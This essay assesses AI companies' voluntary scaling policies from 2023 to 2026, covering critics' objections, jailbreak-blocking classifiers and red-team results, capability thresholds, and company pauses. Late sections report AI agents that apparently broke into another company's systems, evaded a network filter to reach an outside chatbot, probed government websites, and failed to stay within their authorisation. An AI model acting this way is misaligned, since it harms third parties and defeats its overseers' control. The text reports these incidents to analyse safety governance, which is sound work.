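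Reputation can also keep a bad rule in place. Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe" problem, familiar to Collingridge's readers, in which a few experts dominate a field. Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A respected AI testing group that set the wrong threshold could do similar damage, because people would trust the threshold.

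Building capacity is also hard without any rules. Anthropic might have hired some of its safety staff much later if its RSP had not set deadlines, so a rule that is wrong in its details can still produce a useful team.

### Months rather than decades

Ord's figures give a rough sense of how much nearsightedness matters over Anthropic's 20 months rather than the decades he had in mind. Suppose that specific work is worth a tenth as much when done 30 years early, that work on capacity is worth ten times as much, and that both values change at a steady rate. If early specific work keeps a fraction *x* of its value, early work on capacity is worth 1/*x* times what it would be worth later, and starting early is better than waiting when the share of effort spent on capacity exceeds *x*/(1 + *x*).

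| Time before the danger | Value of early work on rules | Value of early work on capacity | Share of effort that must go to capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 months | 0.88 | 1.14 | 47% |
| 3 years | 0.79 | 1.26 | 44% |
| 15 years | 0.32 | 3.16 | 24% |
| 30 years | 0.10 | 10 | 9% |

On these assumptions, a rule written 20 months early loses about an eighth of its value, so nearsightedness would be a weak reason to wait. The gain from building capacity early is also small, but both effects are larger for dangers that are far off. A rule written in 2023 for a danger that arrives in 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI, would keep only about a third of its value.

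The steady rate probably understates how much value the early rules lost, because AI changed so much in those months. If the field moved five times as fast as Ord's figures imply, 20 months would be equivalent to more than eight years at the steady rate, and a rule would keep only about half its value. That loss would be serious, but far smaller than the tenfold one in Ord's paper.

### What the early rules taught

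Karnofsky answered the charge that the first if-then commitments came too early before he made his own criticisms of them. In his 2024 essay, he called them a kind of "minimum viable product", a rough version that a company releases to learn from its faults. The companies had already used similar terms. Google DeepMind described its framework as exploratory, and OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative.

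Karnofsky contrasted AI with nuclear power, where regulators can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor's core. In 2024 there were no clearly dangerous AI models to study and no AI-assisted attacks to count. He thought that solid answers might be impossible until such models existed, by which time the risk could already be significant. Companies that waited for good rules would probably have had no rules in the meantime. He asked critics to worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revised their policies and whether they eventually settled the questions they had left open.

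Ord accepts that some specialist work has to come early, to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. A reader of his paper went further and argued that concrete research teaches things that abstract theorising cannot.

This reply is convincing for some of the lessons. Anthropic learned how ambiguous its thresholds were by testing real models against the ones it had already set, and it is hard to see how a debate in 2023 could have settled the matter. Researchers could have run the same biology tests without attaching a promise to them, but they might not have looked so closely at where the threshold fell. But the political lesson didn't require a scaling policy, since anyone could watch the enthusiasm for regulation fade. And if the critic is right about state hackers, that lesson was available before anyone wrote the rules.

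Learning from a rough first version also depends on correcting it quickly. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), almost 13 months passed between versions 1.0 and 2.0, though five versions appeared between February and July 2026. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and it took a year. By Collingridge's standard this was slow for a document that the company could legally rewrite whenever it liked. Karnofsky blames some of the difficulty on people who saw any loosening as dishonourable, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected this.

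## The case that the fault was voluntary design, not timing

Critics found serious faults in scaling policies within months of the first one. They asked who wrote the rules, who could change them, and how much risk the rules allowed, and they could answer those questions without a dangerous model to study. If the critics were right, a company writing its first policy in 2025 would probably have made the same mistakes.

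### What other dangerous industries do

In 2023, a critic who had spent about ten months working on AI standards for European and international bodies compared the policies with ordinary risk management. A company in a dangerous industry first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then systematically looks for what could go wrong and estimates how likely and serious each problem is. It adds safeguards until the risk falls below the limit, keeps checking that its estimates hold, and reports the results to the people who bear the risk.

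American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to have a calculated core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years. The best operating plants achieve about once in a million years. The scaling policies contained no such figures. Anthropic called accidental risks unlikely without defining the term. The critic also asked why a threshold for biological weapons should depend on whether a model could help most people with a life sciences degree. Nobody could say whether helping only 10% of them would be acceptable, because the policies stated no limit on risk.

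In this scheme, capability tests mainly monitor risks that someone has already identified, and are much less likely to reveal a danger nobody has thought of. The critic's example was Chernobyl, where the engineers had not believed such an accident was possible. The companies had started with the tests and skipped the systematic search for risks that should come first, so they could easily miss, for example, two abilities that are dangerous only in combination.

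Karnofsky's contrast between AI and nuclear power answers part of this, but the critic anticipated the objection. Nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had very few accidents to learn from, and they became better at estimating the risk through repeated attempts.

Lack of evidence explains only some of what was missing. A company can set a limit on the risk it will accept before it has any data, and it can search for risks using methods from other industries. Only the numerical estimates depended on evidence that was scarce in 2023. But a limit is much less useful without good estimates. A company that had promised to keep the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year could not have shown that it was keeping the promise, and it would have been tempted to choose whichever estimate let it continue. The critic proposed that an independent body choose forecasters and risk experts with no conflict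 of interest to make the estimates.

The critic also admitted that the existing international standards were weak and would need a lot of work before they suited general-purpose AI. A policy based on them in 2023 would have been a rough first version, but it would at least have stated a target level of safety.

Karnofsky has since moved some way towards this view. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that if governments wanted to keep the risk low, he would recommend something like American drug regulation, where the developer must make a case that its product is safe but has some freedom in how it does so. He thinks people understand the ASL-3 safeguards well enough to list them, but not the safeguards for more capable models.

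Another early critic warned that testing can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that an RSP gives a company an incentive to meet the policy's conditions whether or not it has solved the underlying problem. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied in 2023 that testing for dangerous capabilities was "mostly a solved problem in theory" and just needed to be done well. Anthropic's later "zone of ambiguity" in biology fits the critic's view better.

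### Whether the policies were promises

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, also objected early. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 dialogue, he distinguished a document that describes what a company expects to do from one that binds the company to do it. He thought companies would avoid putting anything substantive into a document that might bind them. Anthropic's first RSP seemed to him to lack binding force, and he called it an IOU because it left the most important decisions for later.

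Habryka did like conditional commitments. He suggested that companies say when they would stop developing more powerful models and when they would resume, so that outsiders could criticise the conditions. His partner in the dialogue thought it was mostly a benefit that a published policy would be hard to weaken, and that employees could use it to object internally or blow the whistle. Habryka was more worried about whether people would adopt such commitments. He expected researchers to find plenty of evidence within a few years that AI systems were not aligned with their developers, but when he asked people what they would do then, surprisingly often they had no answer.

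In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Habryka argued in response that a policy the company could rewrite at will had never been a commitment. He compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then uses an obscure clause to change its privacy policy and shares them. The users would not accept that the website had only been describing its policy at the time.

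There is good evidence that Anthropic encouraged people to see the policy as a promise. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still referred to "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. When someone complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read it.

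Karnofsky argues that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal, and that the designers had proposed escape clauses from the start, in METR's first post and again in his own Carnegie Endowment essay. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy. Version 2 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a capability threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. But Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving many people the impression that it had bound itself.

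The escape clauses are good evidence of what the designers intended, but they do not settle what Anthropic led other people to expect. They also support the risk-management critic's 2023 objection to METR's clause, which was that every AI company thinks it is one of the responsible ones, so any of them could use its rivals' behaviour as a reason to continue. A policy that stops applying when competition becomes intense will do least when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

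Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had been explaining what the RSP said at the time, and had not claimed that it would never change. He also pointed out that his case for RSPs had always depended heavily on governments turning them into regulation. He now thought this extremely unlikely, and that people should therefore have less confidence in the original plan. Paul Christiano had taken a similar view in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), writing that voluntary action was not enough and that a sufficiently competent government would regulate immediately. So the defenders did not invent the need for regulation afterwards. But Habryka fairly answered that the critic in the 2023 exchange had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause.

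In comments quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic employee Drake Thomas supports much of the criticism. He says that much of the first RSP, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thinks this showed poor judgement and includes himself among those at fault. His account is more convincing than most of the testimony because he likes the new policy and had no obvious reason to concede the point.

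How much people relied on the promise is harder to establish. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, says that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to stricter ones. Thomas agrees that the RSP played some part in recruitment, but disputes that it made regulation less likely. Karnofsky thinks the complaints are probably partly true, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who promised what and who made important decisions because of it.

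### The cost to trust

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. He still thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another when they need to coordinate. He also sees a pattern, since Anthropic had earlier let many people go on believing that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He now wants the company to say what it *intends* to do and stop using the word "committed".

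Mowshowitz's argument is partly about enforcement. Nobody could sue Anthropic for abandoning its RSP, so the main thing holding it to the policy was the anger it would face if it did. Karnofsky complains that this anger makes it hard to correct mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks a promise does little to bind anyone if it can easily be revised without a public reaction.

One commenter compared a promise to pause to nuclear deterrence. A threat to retaliate works only if an enemy believes a country will carry it out even when retaliation no longer does any good. Similarly, a credible promise to pause might have influenced other companies before any pause was necessary. Karnofsky doubts this because he does not see the race to build powerful AI as mainly a coordination problem.

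But few of the critics thought Anthropic should have kept a bad policy just because it had promised to. Habryka considered the old RSP unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should still be held to account for the promise. Williams and Freund would also rather a company be honest about its limits than make commitments it will not keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. On either view, Anthropic would have done better not to make the promise.

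### Where the people and money went

Habryka's broadest complaint is that AI safety advocates could have spent their time better. Around 2023, he and others wanted to persuade governments that AI was already advancing too fast and that they should slow it down directly. He says most of the field instead worked on tests to show companies when a model had become dangerous, and on commitments about what companies would do then. He thinks METR and Apollo Research became the most prestigious places to work in AI safety largely because of this plan, and that the whole effort was a huge waste of resources.

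When another commenter said he was exaggerating, Habryka put the share of talent and funding that went into such plans at around 60%. This was only his impression, and some of his other estimates fit badly with it. He thought Anthropic employed almost half of the people working on AI safety, and at first said most of their work was oriented around the RSP. Karnofsky replied that the RSP had provided a framework for organising the work, which was very different from being the reason for it. Habryka then admitted he had overstated the proportion and suggested 15–20%.

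On those figures, at most a tenth of the people in the field would be working on RSPs at Anthropic. The total would reach 60% only if everyone outside Anthropic were working on similar plans. The estimate could still be about right for funding, or for organisations outside the AI companies, but it is not credible as a share of everyone working on AI safety.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, disputed that her organisation had used up much of the available talent. She said only two or three of its employees had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. Another commenter listed fourteen METR staff with some history in the field, and Barnes accepted that her first claim had been too strong. Many on the list had worked in grantmaking, policy or short research posts, which she had not meant to count. She then named 30 people at Anthropic who she believed had come from technical safety jobs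 elsewhere, though she expected to be wrong about a couple of them.

Barnes makes a good case that METR did not drain people from technical research. Her argument is less effective against Habryka, who thinks good communicators and people who can start organisations are more valuable than technical researchers. Someone who joined METR from a grantmaking job might otherwise have helped campaign for regulation.

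It also matters whether the evaluators' value depended on scaling policies. Karnofsky says that interest in testing came before if-then commitments, attracted more resources throughout, and had other benefits. Barnes says METR's purpose is to make sure an AI catastrophe does not take the world by surprise, and hopes its work will help governments respond well if they become more willing to act. Habryka remembers the case for testing and the case for RSPs as closely linked, both in conversations with people considering joining METR or Apollo Research and when he assessed grants to the two groups. Even if he is right, the money was not necessarily wasted. Another commenter says that both organisations had moved away from the original plan at least a year before the 2026 argument, and that their staff and skills remained useful.

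The comparison also depends on what direct campaigning would have achieved. Habryka points to proposals to make developers liable for harm or to stop the construction of data centres. He thinks SB 1047, a California bill that would have created some direct liability, came closer to success than any law based on capability tests. Karnofsky saw almost no political appetite for slowing AI down immediately, but more for rules based on testing and safeguards. He also thinks a global pause in 2023 would have deprived researchers of valuable time with better models while preventing almost no catastrophic risk.

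Habryka answered that he had not been proposing a sudden pause in 2023. He wanted governments to slow AI gradually, and expected support to take years to build. Both men were judging the politics of February 2026, and neither could show how much support a better-funded campaign would have won.

One participant in the discussion, who had disagreed with Habryka about RSPs, wrote that Habryka's view had "aged better than mine" and promised to explain their own mistakes, but still rejected significant parts of his argument. The concession is some evidence that the early warnings about RSPs were sound, but it does not show that his alternative would have worked.

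### What this position predicts

If the main problem with the voluntary commitments was that companies could release themselves from them, binding rules passed in 2023 would have done better, even with some mistakes in the details. If the main problem was that the commitments were written before people knew enough, binding rules would probably have done worse, because a mistaken threshold is harder to remove from a law than from a company's policy.

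Thomas gives a reason to favour the first view. He says precise if-then commitments worked badly partly because it was extremely hard to choose sensible thresholds years in advance. He sees companies trying them voluntarily as a partial success, since nobody had written the mistake into law.

His point is a strong objection to laws that set specific thresholds, but a much weaker one to laws that set a procedure. A government could have required each developer to state how much risk it would accept and to convince independent reviewers that it was staying within that limit, without prescribing which tests to use. Liability requires even less foresight, because a developer has to pay for the harm whatever form it takes. But the threat of liability means little if the damage is far greater than the company could pay.

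Governments might have refused to pass any of these rules in 2023. Karnofsky's doubts about political will concern whether the rules could have passed, not how well they would have worked. The critics could therefore be right that binding rules would have been better, even if Karnofsky is right that voluntary policies were the best advocates could get.

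## Whether company policies changed conduct once thresholds were reached

A voluntary policy may affect what a company builds and releases, even though the company can drop it at any time. Anthropic's policy had its first serious test in May 2025, when the company could neither confirm nor rule out that Claude Opus 4, its newest model, was capable of helping a novice make a chemical or biological weapon.

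Anthropic activated ASL-3 because of how its policy was worded. The first RSP relied on tests chosen in advance. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.0 replaced them in October 2024 with a duty to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold. Under that rule, an inconclusive result was enough to require stronger safeguards.

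### How ASL-3 led to Constitutional Classifiers

The main threat under ASL-3 was the *jailbreak*, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Seven months before it activated the standard, Anthropic had published a plan to give different customers different levels of access, filter conversations in real time, monitor them more slowly afterwards, and patch new jailbreaks quickly. The slower monitoring might use a cheap model to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.

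The real-time filters became Constitutional Classifiers. A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. The *input classifier* reads a user's request and can block it before the main model answers. The *output classifier* reads the answer as the main model writes it, updating its estimate of the danger with each word or part of a word, and can cut the answer off midway. Using both makes attacks harder. Someone may be able to disguise a question about nerve agents as a question about cooking, but the answer is of little use unless it contains the real chemistry, which the output classifier may catch.

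*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained the classifiers. The researchers wrote a "constitution" listing the kinds of content to allow and to block, and had a language model generate examples of each. Models then translated the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. If a new threat appears, researchers can edit the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

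Outside red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of the classifier system. None found a *universal jailbreak* (a single method that works on most forbidden questions) that drew out as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But this version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. In an automated test of a revised version, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. The revised version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

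The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with its prompt, because attackers had exploited the older output classifier, which evaluated only the answer. A first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that uses more. This cut compute 40-fold compared with running the second classifier on all traffic. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic fell to 0.05%, and Anthropic reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

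These figures come from Anthropic and cover a narrow set of topics, but they show a large improvement in about a year. Karnofsky says Anthropic's models would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, and he thinks its effect on the rest of the company mattered just as much. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the production systems and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure partners selling Claude on their own platforms used the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous, but the RSP gave them a common target and one official responsible for meeting it.

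Karnofsky also describes a less formal effect of Anthropic's May 2025 report, which explained why the company believed it met the ASL-3 standard. When someone later proposed weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

His testimony is plausible because it describes the ordinary workings of an office, and because he doubts whether the result was worth the effort. The cost is further evidence, since it is hard to see a commercial reason to pay almost a quarter more for computing to block questions that few paying customers ask, though a company might fight jailbreaks to avoid embarrassment. In an exchange covered in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed Anthropic's aggressive biology filters among the choices that had cost it something. Mowshowitz agrees about the cost, but adds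 that other considerations had forced Anthropic's choice in several of the cases on Amodei's list.

### Security improved less clearly

Much of the security work under ASL-3 went into limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights. The weights are so large that stealing them over a slow connection would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice the theft.

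Karnofsky thinks the RSP led Anthropic to build up its security staff faster, and that this was good. He is less sure it was right to focus so heavily on model weights, and on one method of protecting them, when the same people could have worked on broader security. Staff were also confused about whether the standard meant something achievable but not very ambitious, or something ambitious that he thinks was out of reach.

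Anthropic also narrowed the standard just before it applied. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the company activated ASL-3. It excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights, from the threats the standard had to protect against, whereas the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. The argument is reasonable, but an independent regulator would probably have wanted to hear it well before the deadline.

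In November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he considered this typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and many may have come from code written after May 2025. Still, it suggests that Anthropic had a lot of ordinary security work left to do after meeting ASL-3.

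### The biology trial

The best direct evidence on whether models help novices with biology comes from the long laboratory trial mentioned earlier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The main measure was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks.

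People with models succeeded 5.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for those without, or roughly four people against five in groups of about 76. The trial therefore could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Even if models had doubled the true success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would probably not have found a statistically significant difference. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

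People can cite the main result as evidence that ASL-3 was premature, or the results on individual tasks as evidence that it was prudent.

If Anthropic had required proof of danger, Claude Opus 4 would not have received the new safeguards, because the trial did not provide that proof. Applying them unnecessarily would have done fairly little harm, wasting some computing and frustrating some biologists. A rule that treats doubt as a reason to act is much harder to follow when the safeguards are more burdensome.

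### Why Anthropic had a reason not to declare the next threshold crossed

The next thresholds in the old RSP covered models that could help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. The policy did not fully specify the safeguards, but people at Anthropic generally understood it to require protection against government hackers. Anthropic quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

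In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the requirements by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anyone at Anthropic who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been recommending something close to a shutdown. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued this gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, which could mislead outsiders about the risk.

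This doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. The closest case is Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic ruled that the model was below the threshold for automating AI research, though it had doubts, as it had with biology. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to publish an explanation of how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic published a sabotage report anyway, which covered much the same subject, so the ruling had little immediate effect on safety work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy abolished the threshold.

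### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause and changed protection against state hackers from a company requirement to a recommendation for the whole industry. It also merged the two thresholds for AI research into one and removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks. Anthropic promised unconditionally to keep the ASL-3 protections it already had.

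Two new kinds of document replaced the old requirements. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals with dates, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not promise to meet. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, estimates the overall danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why Anthropic went ahead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a long section on whether models could sabotage the company's own work, which divides its argument into numbered claims so that critics can challenge each one.

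Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. It will hold back a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a large research team, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe and it cannot yet do the same. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic may never have clear evidence of a long lead. The second condition is not met if even one relevant competitor cannot make a strong safety argument.

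Four further versions followed by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, ask for outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 that threshold had covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. A model now has to replace the expertise that such a project would otherwise need from one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new definition may describe the danger better, but the threshold looks harder to reach. Version 3.4 changed the AI research threshold again and limited access to unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees.

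Anthropic often changed a rule shortly before the rule would have mattered.

| Change | Date | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | March 2025 | ASL-3 activated, May 2025 |
| Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 activated, May 2025 |
| Moved protection against state hackers into industry recommendations and dropped the promise to pause | February 2026 | AI research threshold met, November 2026 |
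| Revised the AI research threshold | 8 July 2026 | METR thinks models from 15 July may already have crossed it |

One innocent explanation is that people read a rule most closely when they are about to apply it. Anthropic also explained each change publicly, and some of its explanations are good. But every change in the table except the last plainly reduced what the company had to do. The pattern supports the critics' view that a company will find a demanding voluntary rule unreasonable around the time the rule begins to constrain it.

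### The threshold met in November 2026

Under version 3.4, the company reaches the AI research threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that much of the increase comes from automation, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold, and doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, because research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power.

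METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested this using the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central estimate that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the strongest internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, which shows that personal productivity is only loosely connected to the overall rate of progress.

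The result is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but said the details could help other developers go faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

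While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic first warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The next day, it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), who quotes the amended version in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible.

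Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once admitting risk no longer triggered unreasonable consequences. The declaration fits his prediction but is weak evidence for it, because METR had just published its findings and a company selling shares can be sued for hiding important information from investors.

The declaration also shows how much version 3.0 had changed the policy. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to protect its weights against state hackers at about this point, or stop. The new one calls for research into better security, records of all critical development work, alignment checks on the models, and Risk Reports with outside review. Some of this was already under way.

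On 30 November Anthropic went further than the policy required. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will extend the delay if security and safety work is not far enough along. It moved more than 100 additional employees to that work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

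In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents these steps as a first attempt to follow principles that he wants governments to write into law. The RSP did not require these steps. The threshold may have prompted them, since they came only 20 days after Anthropic declared it met, but public alarm over a summer of AI break-ins may have prompted them too. The steps are also modest, as Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted.

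### OpenAI's thresholds, pauses and cancelled release

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework required adequate safeguards before it released a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical. OpenAI followed the rule for High models with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-6 Astra tested the rule for Critical models.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model Astra and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. In September it confirmed the rating. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and the version it sold to the public refused advanced cyber requests. This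 was the sort of result the 2023 framework was meant to produce, since OpenAI had named the dangerous ability years before finding it in a model and then withheld it from most customers.

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In August it paused one kind of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Axios reported the news under the headline *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

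In September OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and otherwise using its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Two news agencies attributed the pause to something models had already done, but they cited different incidents. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an agent that had evaded a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

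Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns.

| Step in 2026 | Did the written policy require it? | Did an incident prompt it? |
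| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause of some internal work on Astra, August | Probably, once OpenAI could not rule out Critical | Possibly, since Hugging Face was less than three weeks earlier |
| Two-week halt to some training, August | Not by any capability threshold | Yes |
| Limits on Astra's cyber abilities, September | Yes | Not directly |
| Broad pause on models using tools, September | Not by any capability threshold | Yes |
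| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | Not by any capability threshold | Internal tests did, after a run of incidents |

The framework worked best for assessing how much a model could help an attacker, the question it was designed to answer. It had no threshold for a model that breaks into other people's computers without being asked. The 2025 version mentioned models that undermine safeguards, but only as a subject for research.

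The policy may still have helped with steps it did not require. A company that already employs people to test models and debate their release is better placed to notice that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority, and to act on the finding. But Hugging Face had also shown OpenAI's leaders what could go wrong, which might have made any company more careful.

### Evidence from outside the companies

Nearly everyone who says that a scaling policy caused a safeguard works for the company that wrote the policy. Comparisons between companies are a partial check on these claims. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three with policies dating from 2023 or 2024, reported substantial testing for abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as biological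 terrorism. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Meta and xAI, whose policies came later, each received a D, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had not published a policy, received an F.

The American safety institute's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found a similar gap. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the company cannot surround them with classifiers like those Anthropic runs on its own computers. That difference explains some of the gap between the companies' safeguards in general, and it is unrelated to which company wrote a policy first.

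Both comparisons also have a selection problem. Anthropic's founders cared about catastrophic risk before they wrote a policy, and they would probably have built some of the same safeguards without one. The policy could reflect that concern and have had little effect of its own on what the company did.

Timing does not distinguish between these explanations either. OpenAI introduced its stronger biological safeguards two months after Anthropic, and Anthropic writes that some companies have since adopted similar classifiers. The other companies may have copied Anthropic, as it had hoped, or they may have built models with similar abilities at about the same time and discovered the same problem. Amodei describes how copying could happen without a formal policy. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies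 then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates will name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear.

There is stronger independent evidence that the safeguards themselves improved. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological questions in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. They still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The comparison supports Anthropic's claim that such filters can work, but not its claim about why companies built them.

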